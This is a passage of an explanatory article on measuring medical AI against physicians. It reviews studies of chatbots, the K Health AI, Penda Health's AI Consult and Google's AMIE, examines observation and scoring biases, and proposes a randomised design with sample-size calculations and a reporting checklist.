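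The AI system's value also depends on what care its users would otherwise have received. If 10 of 100 users would have seen a cardiologist, 60 an ordinary doctor and 30 nobody, the system adds about 20 correctly managed patients overall, with 1.5 fewer in the first group, 9 more in the second and 12 more in the third. A study that compared it only with cardiologists would make it look harmful.

An announced test is the right way to compare AI with the cardiologists' best work. Any extra effort they make because they are being assessed belongs in the score, as long as they have their usual time, test results and reference tools. In a comparison with ordinary visits, the same extra effort would bias the result. For people who would otherwise see nobody, doctors are the wrong comparison group. Researchers would have to follow people who can't get an appointment, some with the AI and some without,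 and count how many in each group sought help too late and how many went to hospital needlessly.

Sometimes the alternative to AI is a health worker with much less training than a doctor. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) describe a plan to study whether AI could help community health workers in Rwanda, who often lack formal clinical training. They would audio-record the workers' consultations. Being recorded may change how the workers behave, as it may have done for the American paediatricians who prescribed fewer antibiotics when taped.

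Researchers have compared AI with ordinary visits in at least four ways, and observation can affect each of them differently.

### The same actors at the clinic and at the keyboard

The most direct method is to give doctors and chatbots the same standardised patients. Si, Meng and colleagues did this in China in February 2025, in *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases*. Eight actors played patients with unstable angina or asthma and consulted primary care physicians in Luohe and the chatbots ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The physicians as a group and each chatbot received 40 visits or conversations, half for each disease. A year earlier, two actors had held 384 conversations with ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu.

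| Result | Physicians | ERNIE Bot | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential checklist items completed | 37% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| Correct diagnosis | 25% | 77% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one correct drug | 10% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| At least one unnecessary test | 35% | 92% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one inappropriate drug | 20% | 58% | 67.5% | 60% |

The physicians had consented in writing and did not know which diseases the actors would present. Si and colleagues do not report whether any physician recognised an actor. This omission matters little for diagnosis, because a doctor who recognises an actor will probably take more care. If the physicians had recognised every actor and scored 13 points higher as a result, their score with ordinary patients would be 12%, and the chatbots' lead would be larger. Doctors who recognised an actor might order either more or fewer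 unnecessary tests.

The scoring is a bigger concern than detection. An answer counted as correct if any of the diagnoses in it was right, which favours a chatbot that lists several. Counting only ERNIE Bot's first suggestion lowers its accuracy from 77% to 55.5%. Si and colleagues describe the chatbots' drop as slight, which is hard to reconcile with ERNIE Bot's loss of 22 points, although 55.5% is still more than twice the physicians' score. They also found that unnecessary tests and drugs were about as common among chatbots as among physicians when they counted only first suggestions, but a patient receives the whole list.

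The physicians may also have lost credit for sensible caution. They ordered an average of 2.8 tests and prescribed 0.65 drugs per visit. A doctor who wanted to see an ECG before diagnosing or prescribing could score zero on both diagnosis and treatment, and none of the four quality scores gave credit for referring the patient to a hospital. An "unnecessary test" also means something slightly different for physicians and chatbots, because the patient pays for a test the physician orders that day but pays for one a chatbot suggests only if someone acts on the suggestion.

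ERNIE Bot's asthma results show how much the actor can contribute to a diagnosis. The chatbot completed only 5% of the essential checklist items but diagnosed 78% of the cases. *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (2025), a working paper, includes the script, in which the main complaint is wheezing and coughing on and off for two years, worse in the past week. That is close to a textbook description of asthma. The physicians worked from the same script, so the script doesn't explain their low score. But a chatbot that needs so few questions with this patient may do worse with someone who types only that they feel out of breath.

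Forty visits are enough to establish a gap of this size, but not to show that a chatbot is always right. The published confidence interval for DeepSeek's diagnoses runs from 100% to 100%, but with 40 correct answers out of 40, the true rate could be as low as about 91%. More conversations about the same two diseases would narrow that range but would not show how accurately DeepSeek diagnoses other diseases.

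### Advice set against decisions already made

Researchers can avoid staging visits by scoring decisions that doctors have already made. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) used this method at Cedars-Sinai Connect, an American online clinic. Patients answered about 25 questions in a chat. The AI then suggested a diagnosis, drugs, tests and referrals, and the patient saw a physician by video. Experienced physicians later rated the AI's suggestions and the treating physicians' decisions in a sample weighted to represent 461 visits from June and July 2024.

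The reviewers rated 77% of the AI's recommendations and 67% of the physicians' decisions as optimal. They rated the two equally in 68% of visits, the AI higher in 21% and the physician higher in 11%.

The Hawthorne effect is a small problem in this study because the researchers chose the visits after they had taken place, so the 18 treating physicians could not have tried harder because of the study. The clinic recorded its video visits, but it did so routinely.

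However, the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and employees of K Health, which developed the AI and funded the study, took part in the reviewing. The AI's lead in optimal ratings is about 46 of the 461 visits, so reviewers could have produced it by favouring the AI in one visit in ten. The ratings left plenty of room for judgement, since nearly 60% of the visits in which the AI and the physician disagreed needed a third reviewer (Dinerstein, 2025, *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?*).

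The AI may also have influenced the physicians' decisions. The physicians could see its advice by scrolling down, and nobody knows how many did. Any who followed it would have made the two sets of decisions more alike and reduced the AI's lead.

The AI also did not have to handle every patient. It withheld its full recommendations when its confidence about whether someone needed emergency care was too low, and the researchers excluded those 133 visits, about a fifth of the 639 with suitable symptoms and complete records. The treating physicians had to decide what to do for those patients too. The results therefore apply to visits in which the AI's confidence was high enough, but a clinic would need to know how well the whole service works, including for patients the AI hands over to physicians.

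The AI and the physicians also had different information, because the AI made its recommendations before the video call. Zeltzer and colleagues concluded that physicians adapted better when new information emerged during the visit. But the AI never had to tell a patient who wanted antibiotics that they wouldn't help. That conversation may explain some of the physicians' departures from guidelines, and a fair test of AI in the same role would have to include it.

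### A tool in half the consulting rooms

A clinic that wants AI to help its staff rather than replace them needs to know what happens when clinicians use it. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested this twice with a tool called AI Consult. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record as the clinician fills it in, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can ignore its advice.

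*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where a randomly chosen half of the clinicians were given an AI tool. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a one-month introductory period, the group with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7 to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7 to 18%). That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

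Random assignment made the two groups of clinicians comparable at the start, but Penda then gave the AI group more than the tool. It tracked how often each clinician in that group left a red alert unresolved, told them how they ranked against their peers, and coached them. In the other group, the tool ran without showing alerts, and clinicians received no ranking or coaching. The study therefore measures the combined effect of the tool, ranking and coaching.

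In the introductory month, before active coaching began, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Korom and colleagues credit the later improvement to Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use the tool. Some of the improvement may be a Hawthorne effect, because a clinician who knows a manager is counting unresolved alerts has a reason to resolve them. The tool also became faster during the first month, so comparing the two periods can't isolate the effect of monitoring. A cleaner study would coach and rank both groups and show the alerts to only one.

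Better notes could also have made the AI group's care look better than it was. The reviewing physicians saw only the records, and the AI group wrote longer ones (about 600 characters against 490 by the end). A tool that raises an alert when something is missing from the notes will improve the notes even if the clinician had already asked the question. This is especially likely for errors of history taking and examination, which showed the largest reduction, 32%. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

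*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that began at Penda four days after the rollout study ended. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, who have three years of training. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. The interviewers who telephoned the patients did not know which group each patient was in.

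Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those in the control group, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no difference. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. Reviewers again judged the notes to be better with AI.

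Both studies found better records, but neither showed that patients recovered more often. AI may have improved the notes more than the care. Most patients in primary care may also get better even after a mistake, which would make recovery a poor measure of quality. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The clinical officers in both groups had consented to the trial and knew whether they had the AI. Even if observation made both groups equally careful, it could still hide part of the AI's benefit. Suppose clinicians normally make a mistake in 30 of 100 visits and the tool prevents half of them, or 15. If being in a trial lowers the number of mistakes to 20 before the tool is used, the same tool prevents only 10, a third fewer than in ordinary work. Penda's regular audits may have a similar effect all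 year round.

Some clinicians in the control group may also have already learned from the tool. In the rollout study, the share of AI-group visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. Any of them who were later in the trial's control group would have kept those habits.

These trials measure what clinicians do with AI advice, which may differ a lot from the advice itself. In Agweyu and colleagues' study, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the tool's outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. A clinic deciding whether to buy the tool needs results that include this behaviour, but those results are much less informative about a patient who consults a chatbot alone.

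### Real patients, with a physician watching

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients completed a text chat with Google's AMIE system up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a Boston primary care practice. A physician watched each chat on a shared screen, ready to stop it if it became unsafe, but never had to. The clinician who saw the patient was meant to receive the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the appointment.

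For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Blinded reviewers found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists and the clinicians', but they rated the clinicians' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

Although the appointments were real, the clinicians' results don't cleanly measure routine care, because the clinicians knew about the study and many had read AMIE's work before seeing the patient. When they had the chance to read it, they said in 57% of cases that it had probably or definitely changed what they did. The study therefore largely compares AMIE alone with clinicians who had AMIE's help. The clinicians could also examine the patient and read the full medical record, while AMIE could do neither.

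The same overlap may have raised AMIE's 90%. The researchers took each eventual diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later, and in 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed it. In many of those 52 cases, the diagnosis was the clinician's judgement, perhaps made with AMIE's list at hand. If a clinician adopted a wrong suggestion from the list and no test contradicted it, the researchers would have counted AMIE as correct. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed.

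The patients in this study also knew they were being observed, because a physician was reading along. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may have discouraged patients from challenging AMIE with things they had read online, and such challenges can make a chatbot's answers less safe. They also name the Hawthorne effect as a possible reason for inflated ratings in the surveys and interviews.

Even so, the patients tended to rate AMIE lower than actors had in earlier AMIE studies. The comparison is rough because those studies used a different version of AMIE. Actors also have no medical secrets of their own to protect and no diagnosis to worry about. The patients rated AMIE's empathy and its handling of their concerns lower than the reviewing physicians did, and fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. If being watched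 made patients more generous, unobserved patients would be even less satisfied.

A comparison with routine care therefore needs ordinary conditions for the AI as well as for the doctors. Patients should use their own words and devices, with nobody helping them log in or correcting the AI afterwards. The Boston study required a laptop or desktop computer and excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints.

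The comparison also has to include people who give up or can't get the system to work. Of the 114 patients who started with AMIE, two were ineligible and 12 dropped out because of technical problems, system failures or departures from the protocol. Counting those 12 as failures would lower AMIE's 90% to 80%. This is harsh, because some of the trouble came from the screen-sharing that the supervision required. But a clinic that offers the system to everyone will be disappointed if it works well only for patients who finish the conversation. Patients who never manage to get an appointment also need to be counted as failures of routine care.

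### Telling half the doctors

None of these four designs measures how much the doctors' results depended on whether they knew a particular visit was a test. A randomised experiment could measure this directly.

Researchers would recruit doctors who agree to see standardised patients at some point over several months. They would randomly divide the doctors into two groups and send the same actors, with the same cases, to all of them in their own clinics. Just before each of these visits, researchers would message doctors in one group to say that the next patient is an actor and the consultation will be scored. The other group would get no message. Queues, equipment, fees and scripts would be the same on average in both groups, so any difference in scores would come from knowing which visits were tests.

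Neither the actors nor the people scoring the recordings should know which doctors have received the message. The same actors would also present the same cases to the AI. Suppose the doctors manage 60% of cases correctly when told they are being tested and 50% when not told, and the AI manages 57%. The AI is then three percentage points behind doctors who know they are being tested and seven points ahead of doctors in their ordinary work. A study that included only the doctors who were told would have found that doctors did better than the AI.

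To plan for a difference between 50% and 60%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of visits in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

This assumes that every visit is to a different doctor. It is cheaper to send several actors to each doctor, but visits to the same doctor tend to have similar results and so add less information. With four visits per doctor and an intraclass correlation of 0.1 (a tenth of the variation in results comes from lasting differences between doctors), the number of visits has to rise by a factor of:

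1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3

That gives about 500 visits in each group, or 1,000 visits to 250 doctors in all. US programmes have paid $30 to $100 a visit, so the actors would cost $30,000 to $100,000.

| Correct when not told | Correct when told | Visits per group, one per doctor | Visits per group, four per doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 | 2,030 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 | 500 |
| 50% | 63% | 225 | 290 |

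The last row corresponds to the 13-point jump in Arusha. If the effect is closer to the later Arusha estimate of 3 percent, even the numbers in the first row would be far too small.

The correlation of 0.1 is also a guess, and the right value depends on the outcome being measured. The Penda trial's planned sample implies a value of about 0.006 for treatment failure, which depends more on the patient's illness than on the clinician. Actors' ratings of American doctors' communication gave values of 0.30 to 0.46. With a correlation of 0.3, the experiment would need about 730 visits in each group, so a small pilot to estimate the correlation would be worth the money.

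If doctors in the group without messages recognised 10% of the actors and behaved as if they had been told, a true difference of 10 points would appear as nine, and the study would need about 620 visits per group instead of 500. A third group of doctors, visited without their consent under a waiver from an ethics committee, could show whether consenting had made the others more careful.

Each doctor could instead receive two visits with a message and two without. About 175 doctors would then be enough if they all react to the message in much the same way, because each doctor serves as his or her own comparison. But an announced visit shows the doctor what the actors and cases are like, so the unannounced visits become easier to spot. Using separate groups reduces this risk but costs more.

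### What to report

A study that compares AI with physicians should report:

- **The alternative to AI.** Say whether the patients would otherwise get a specialist's best work, an ordinary visit, a less-trained health worker or nothing.
- **What the physicians knew.** Give the date of consent, what the researchers told them about the cases and the AI, and whether they knew which visits counted.
- **Detection.** For unannounced visits, report how many actors the physicians recognised, and the results with and without those visits.
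- **The physicians.** Report how many took part, how many declined, how many cases each one handled and how much their scores varied.
- **Working conditions.** List the time, equipment, test results and reference tools available to each side, and whether they typed or talked.
- **Contact between the two sides.** Say whether the physicians could see the AI's advice, and how many did.
- **Monitoring.** If only one group received coaching, feedback or rankings, say so next to the main result.
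- **The AI's missing cases.** Count the patients it declined to advise, the conversations that failed and any human corrections.
- **Scoring.** Give results for the first diagnosis as well as the full list, report unnecessary tests and harmful drugs separately, and say whether the scorers knew which answers came from AI.
- **The bias needed to change the conclusion.** State how many points the physicians' score would have to be off for the result to reverse.
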